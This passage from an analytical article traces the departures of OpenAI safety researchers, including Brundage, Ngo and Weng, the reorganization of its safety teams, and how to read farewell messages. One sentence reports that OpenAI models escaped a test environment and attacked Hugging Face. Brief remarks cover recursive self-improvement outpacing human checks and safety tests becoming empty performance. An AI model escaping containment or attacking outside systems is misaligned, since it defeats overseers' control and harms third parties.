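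Reassigning researchers does not preserve their research if the new team has other priorities. Campbell is only one person, however, and some of her subjects were far from OpenAI's main business. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had worked with Brundage, also left in November. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors still worked there. Few of his early collaborators were left to carry on the work, although the count may include some people twice and five years is a long time at a young company.

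Mission Alignment, which took over some of Brundage's projects, lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, the company called this a routine reorganization and said the staff were doing similar work. In July, Achiam announced that he was leaving too. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, he gave no specific reason but thought the mission could also be pursued outside the leading labs. Yicai also wrote that he had lost the power to review new products before launch when he changed roles in February. Platformer described the team's purpose only as promoting OpenAI's mission, so it is unclear how much power he had before then.

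The fate of the Preparedness team is disputed. OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, though it said he would continue to do safety work. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that this was only weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle separate risks. Constantin objected that no single team has a view of all the risks, though Jain should have one if OpenAI's account is right.

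OpenAI still responds to danger. In August 2026 it said it was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). But people who worked on safety continued to leave and to ask for outside controls. That October, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had quit and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

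After the reorganization, it is clearer where the people went than what became of Brundage's job. His work on the world's readiness had successors. OpenAI described the chief futurist's role as studying how AI would reshape society and helping institutions prepare, according to Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet. It also hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, to lead a team called Strategic Futures, with a short handover from Achiam. It is harder to find a successor for the other half of the job, which was telling the executives and the board where OpenAI itself was unready. Staff on other teams could still raise such concerns, as Brundage had urged them to, but doing so was no longer anyone's main task in the same way.

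Brundage became more openly critical after he left. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, a 2019 language model it had released in stages as a precaution. He had worked on that release, and he objected to a new OpenAI document that treated the caution as a mistake. He feared the company would come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on a concern.

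In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote independent audits of frontier AI companies. His farewell post had already argued that companies cut corners partly because they expect their rivals to do the same and cannot verify otherwise. He wanted to find ways for companies to prove their systems were safe without revealing their secrets.

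## Lilian Weng and Richard Ngo leave in November

Within three weeks of Brundage's announcement, two more people working on safety said they were leaving OpenAI. Lilian Weng, the vice president of research and safety, announced her resignation on 8 November 2024. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had worked under Brundage, announced his on 13 November, and both finished on 15 November. Ngo told colleagues that the past year had made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would do good. Weng expressed no doubts. Of the two departures, Mowshowitz's next weekly issue covered only Ngo's.

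### What Weng said

Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 and first worked on robotics. According to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, she helped train a humanlike robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube without real-world training data. From 2021 she led applied research, where her team built classifiers for harmful content and methods to make language models' output safer. After GPT-4's release, she took charge of bringing together OpenAI's Safety Systems team. Much of this work concerned models that people were already using or soon would be, so she does not clearly belong among the AGI safety staff Kokotajlo counted in August.

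AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes* quotes her warm farewell message, in which she said she felt "ready to reset and explore something new" after seven years (slightly fewer, if she arrived in 2018). She was proud of the Safety Systems team and had "extremely high confidence that the team will continue thriving". She did not say where she was going next. The quoted message contains no criticism of OpenAI, and Huxiu noted that she had not publicly criticized the company. Huxiu also wrote that she did not leave over a difference of beliefs, but a friendly message cannot establish that.

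Outsiders could later check her forecast about the team. Johannes Heidecke took over as head of safety systems in 2024 and left in summer 2026, when OpenAI moved its safety organization under research. The Next Web noted that this was the second such move in less than two years. Mark Chen told employees that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The team lasted longer than Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but it's harder to say whether it thrived.

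### What Ngo said

Ngo joined OpenAI from Google DeepMind in 2021 and worked on forecasting and governance. He was better known outside the company than his position might suggest. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* called his departure "particularly symbolic" because he was influential among AI safety researchers and had worked on the subject since 2018, long before it became fashionable.

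In the message he posted to OpenAI's Slack and then made public, Ngo wrote that he had no single primary reason for leaving. He had worked under Brundage for three years, so it felt natural to go too after Brundage left. He also wanted to develop his ideas more publicly and with a wider range of people.

In his most critical sentence, Ngo, a governance researcher, said that he still had "many unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", and that these had made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He did not list the events. The twelve months began within days of the board's dismissal of Altman and included the end of Superalignment, the dispute over exit agreements and the reported plan to remove the nonprofit's control. He could have meant any or all of these.

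He also wrote that OpenAI seemed well on track to make AGI, but that he and others had gradually realized how much harder it was to help ensure a good outcome, especially to prevent existential risks. He attributed this partly to the difficulty of planning for the future, and partly to the prospect of AGI being so vast that it could amplify people's biases, rationalizations and tribalism, including his own. A researcher at Anthropic or a university would face both problems, so this part of the message is less of an accusation against OpenAI than a short quotation can suggest.

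Ngo also praised his colleagues and wrote that he had enjoyed his time at OpenAI. He expected the stakes to keep rising and hoped that those who stayed would act with integrity and be clear about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission".

Mowshowitz's version of the message refers to the "succeeding" part of OpenAI's mission, while Transformer's refers to the "go well" part. Transformer's wording is clearer, since AGI could succeed as a technology or a business and still turn out badly for people.

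### Mowshowitz's response

Mowshowitz covered the resignation the next day in *AI #90: The Wall*, under the heading "Richard Ngo Resigns From OpenAI". He wrote that a week earlier he would have named Ngo if asked who was left at OpenAI to speak prominently about "notkilleveryoneism", his word for preventing AI from killing everyone. He applauded Ngo's courage and wished him well. But as with Brundage's departure, he worried that nobody would remain who could argue for these concerns inside the company or keep track of what was going on there.

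He also argued that many people who fear AGI would never have worked at OpenAI, so those who did had already decided they could accept its faults. He found it more alarming that such people, some of them very senior, were concluding "one by one" that they could not continue or could not make acceptable progress there.

This is probably his best argument about the November exits, because it answers the objection that the people leaving had always been hostile to the company. But it goes a little further than Ngo's own message. Ngo wrote that it had become harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would do good, and he gave other reasons for going. The departures also weren't entirely "one by one". Brundage's exit helped prompt Ngo's, and Rosie Campbell cited it too when she resigned soon afterwards. Counting all three as separate judgments on OpenAI would give too much weight to Brundage's.

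Outsiders also can't easily tell who was left to object. Mowshowitz was thinking of people who spoke prominently about the danger, but an employee can argue with managers without posting about it. Josh Achiam, for one, had just become head of mission alignment.

*AI #90* does not mention Weng, although it was the first issue after her announcement and covered Greg Brockman's return from leave. Mowshowitz did not explain the omission. Weng outranked Ngo, and her exit would have lengthened Mowshowitz's list of departing safety staff. He may have missed it, or he may have cared less about Safety Systems than about people who discussed the risk of extinction. His remark that Ngo was the person he would have named fits the second explanation, since Weng had still been at OpenAI a week earlier.

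A week later, *AI #91* included some of Ngo's thoughts on power. He thought that much of public life was "kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for a performance that everyone involved treats as real, and that what actually moved events was usually hidden. He expected the gap between legal precedent and real power to grow as people began to take AGI seriously, and pointed to what had happened with OpenAI's board. He also worried that tests of AI models for dangerous abilities could become kayfabe, with serious people discussing them while the most important decisions about AGI were made on other grounds.

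Ngo did not give any of this as his reason for resigning, but it makes his message easier to understand. If he suspected that formal authority and safety tests might matter little in a crisis, he had reason to doubt that governance research inside OpenAI would do much good. It also suggests that the fight over the board was one of his unanswered questions, though he never said so.

### What a farewell can show

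Ngo asked people to read his farewell message more literally than most, because he had tried to include only things he straightforwardly believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, replied that he hoped Ngo would someday be free to say *all* the things he believed.

Departing employees have plenty of reasons to leave it out. Those who owned equity still depended on OpenAI for chances to sell it. Some may have close friends on the staff, or may be handing over a team that will read the farewell closely. An angry farewell could also put off the next employer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading labs as a tightly connected ecosystem in which rivals invest in one another and hire from the same small group of researchers.

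Ngo had thought that working at OpenAI barely affected what he posted on Twitter, and it became obvious to him only after he quit that he had been wrong. Mowshowitz commented that pretty much everyone is affected this way, whether they admit it to themselves or not. Ngo wrote his farewell while he was still an employee, so it may have been more restrained than he realized, even though he was trying to be completely sincere.

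An outsider can therefore learn more from doubts in a farewell message than from their absence. Suppose, for illustration, that half the people leaving an AI company are going at least partly over safety, that 30% of them express doubts about safety in their farewells, and that 5% of the others express similar doubts for some other reason. An outsider who reads a message with doubts should then raise the probability that safety was a reason from 50% to about 86%. If the message contains no doubts, the probability falls only to about 42%.

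But it does fall, so a friendly goodbye should count for something. In May, Mowshowitz had discounted silence because the exit agreements banned criticism. By November OpenAI had released most former employees from that ban, so silence should have counted for somewhat more. Weng's message is therefore slight evidence that she did not leave in protest. It can't show that she had no worries, much less that she was hiding any.

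Ngo's message supports the firmer conclusion that a well-informed employee who wanted AGI to go well had lost some of his trust in OpenAI. But neither he nor Weng described a test that OpenAI had skipped or a warning it had ignored. The Wall Street Journal's account of the rushed work on GPT-4o is better evidence of how the company treated safety than either farewell, because it was about a specific decision.

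### What they did next

Ngo said he was not immediately looking for another job and would spend the next few months mostly on independent research into AI governance and the theory of alignment. He stayed independent for much longer than that. *Dreamers and Doomers*, an episode of the Manifold podcast, introduces him as an independent researcher and philosopher and mentions *The Gentle Romance*, his collection of 22 stories about the effects of advanced AI, published in December 2025. Leaving a leading lab without a new employer is a fairly costly signal in Mowshowitz's sense, though Ngo also gained the freedom he had said he wanted.

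Weng became a cofounder of Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. She may have meant it literally when she said she wanted to "explore something new", although nobody has shown that she already planned to cofound the lab when she resigned from OpenAI.

Weng left Thinking Machines in late July 2026. She told colleagues in a note that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, quotes her saying that constant stress and work had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was rehiring her. According to Huxiu, she would lead a senior team supporting research across the company, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve the methods used to build their successors.

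Some people found it odd that she would leave a startup for her health and immediately join one of the most competitive companies in the industry. According to Huxiu, she wanted to escape the unlimited responsibility of a cofounder but still do AI research. This fits her note, in which she hoped her next job would not be as a cofounder, and Axios's report that she wanted a more focused position. By Huxiu's count, only two of the startup's six original cofounders remained after she left.

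Weng's return to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement makes it harder to interpret her 2024 exit as a protest. Many people who worry about AGI consider recursive self-improvement especially dangerous, because AI could start to advance faster than anyone can check it. If Weng had left because she thought OpenAI was careless with safety, she would have needed a strong reason to go back and do this work.

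Weng may have had concerns about OpenAI when she left. In 20 months her opinion of the company could have changed, or she could have decided that such research needed someone with her experience of safety. Axios notes that researchers also choose employers for their computing power, influence and pay, so her return is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety record. If she had publicly attacked the company in November 2024, OpenAI might have been less eager to rehire her, which is why people who may want to come back tend to leave politely.
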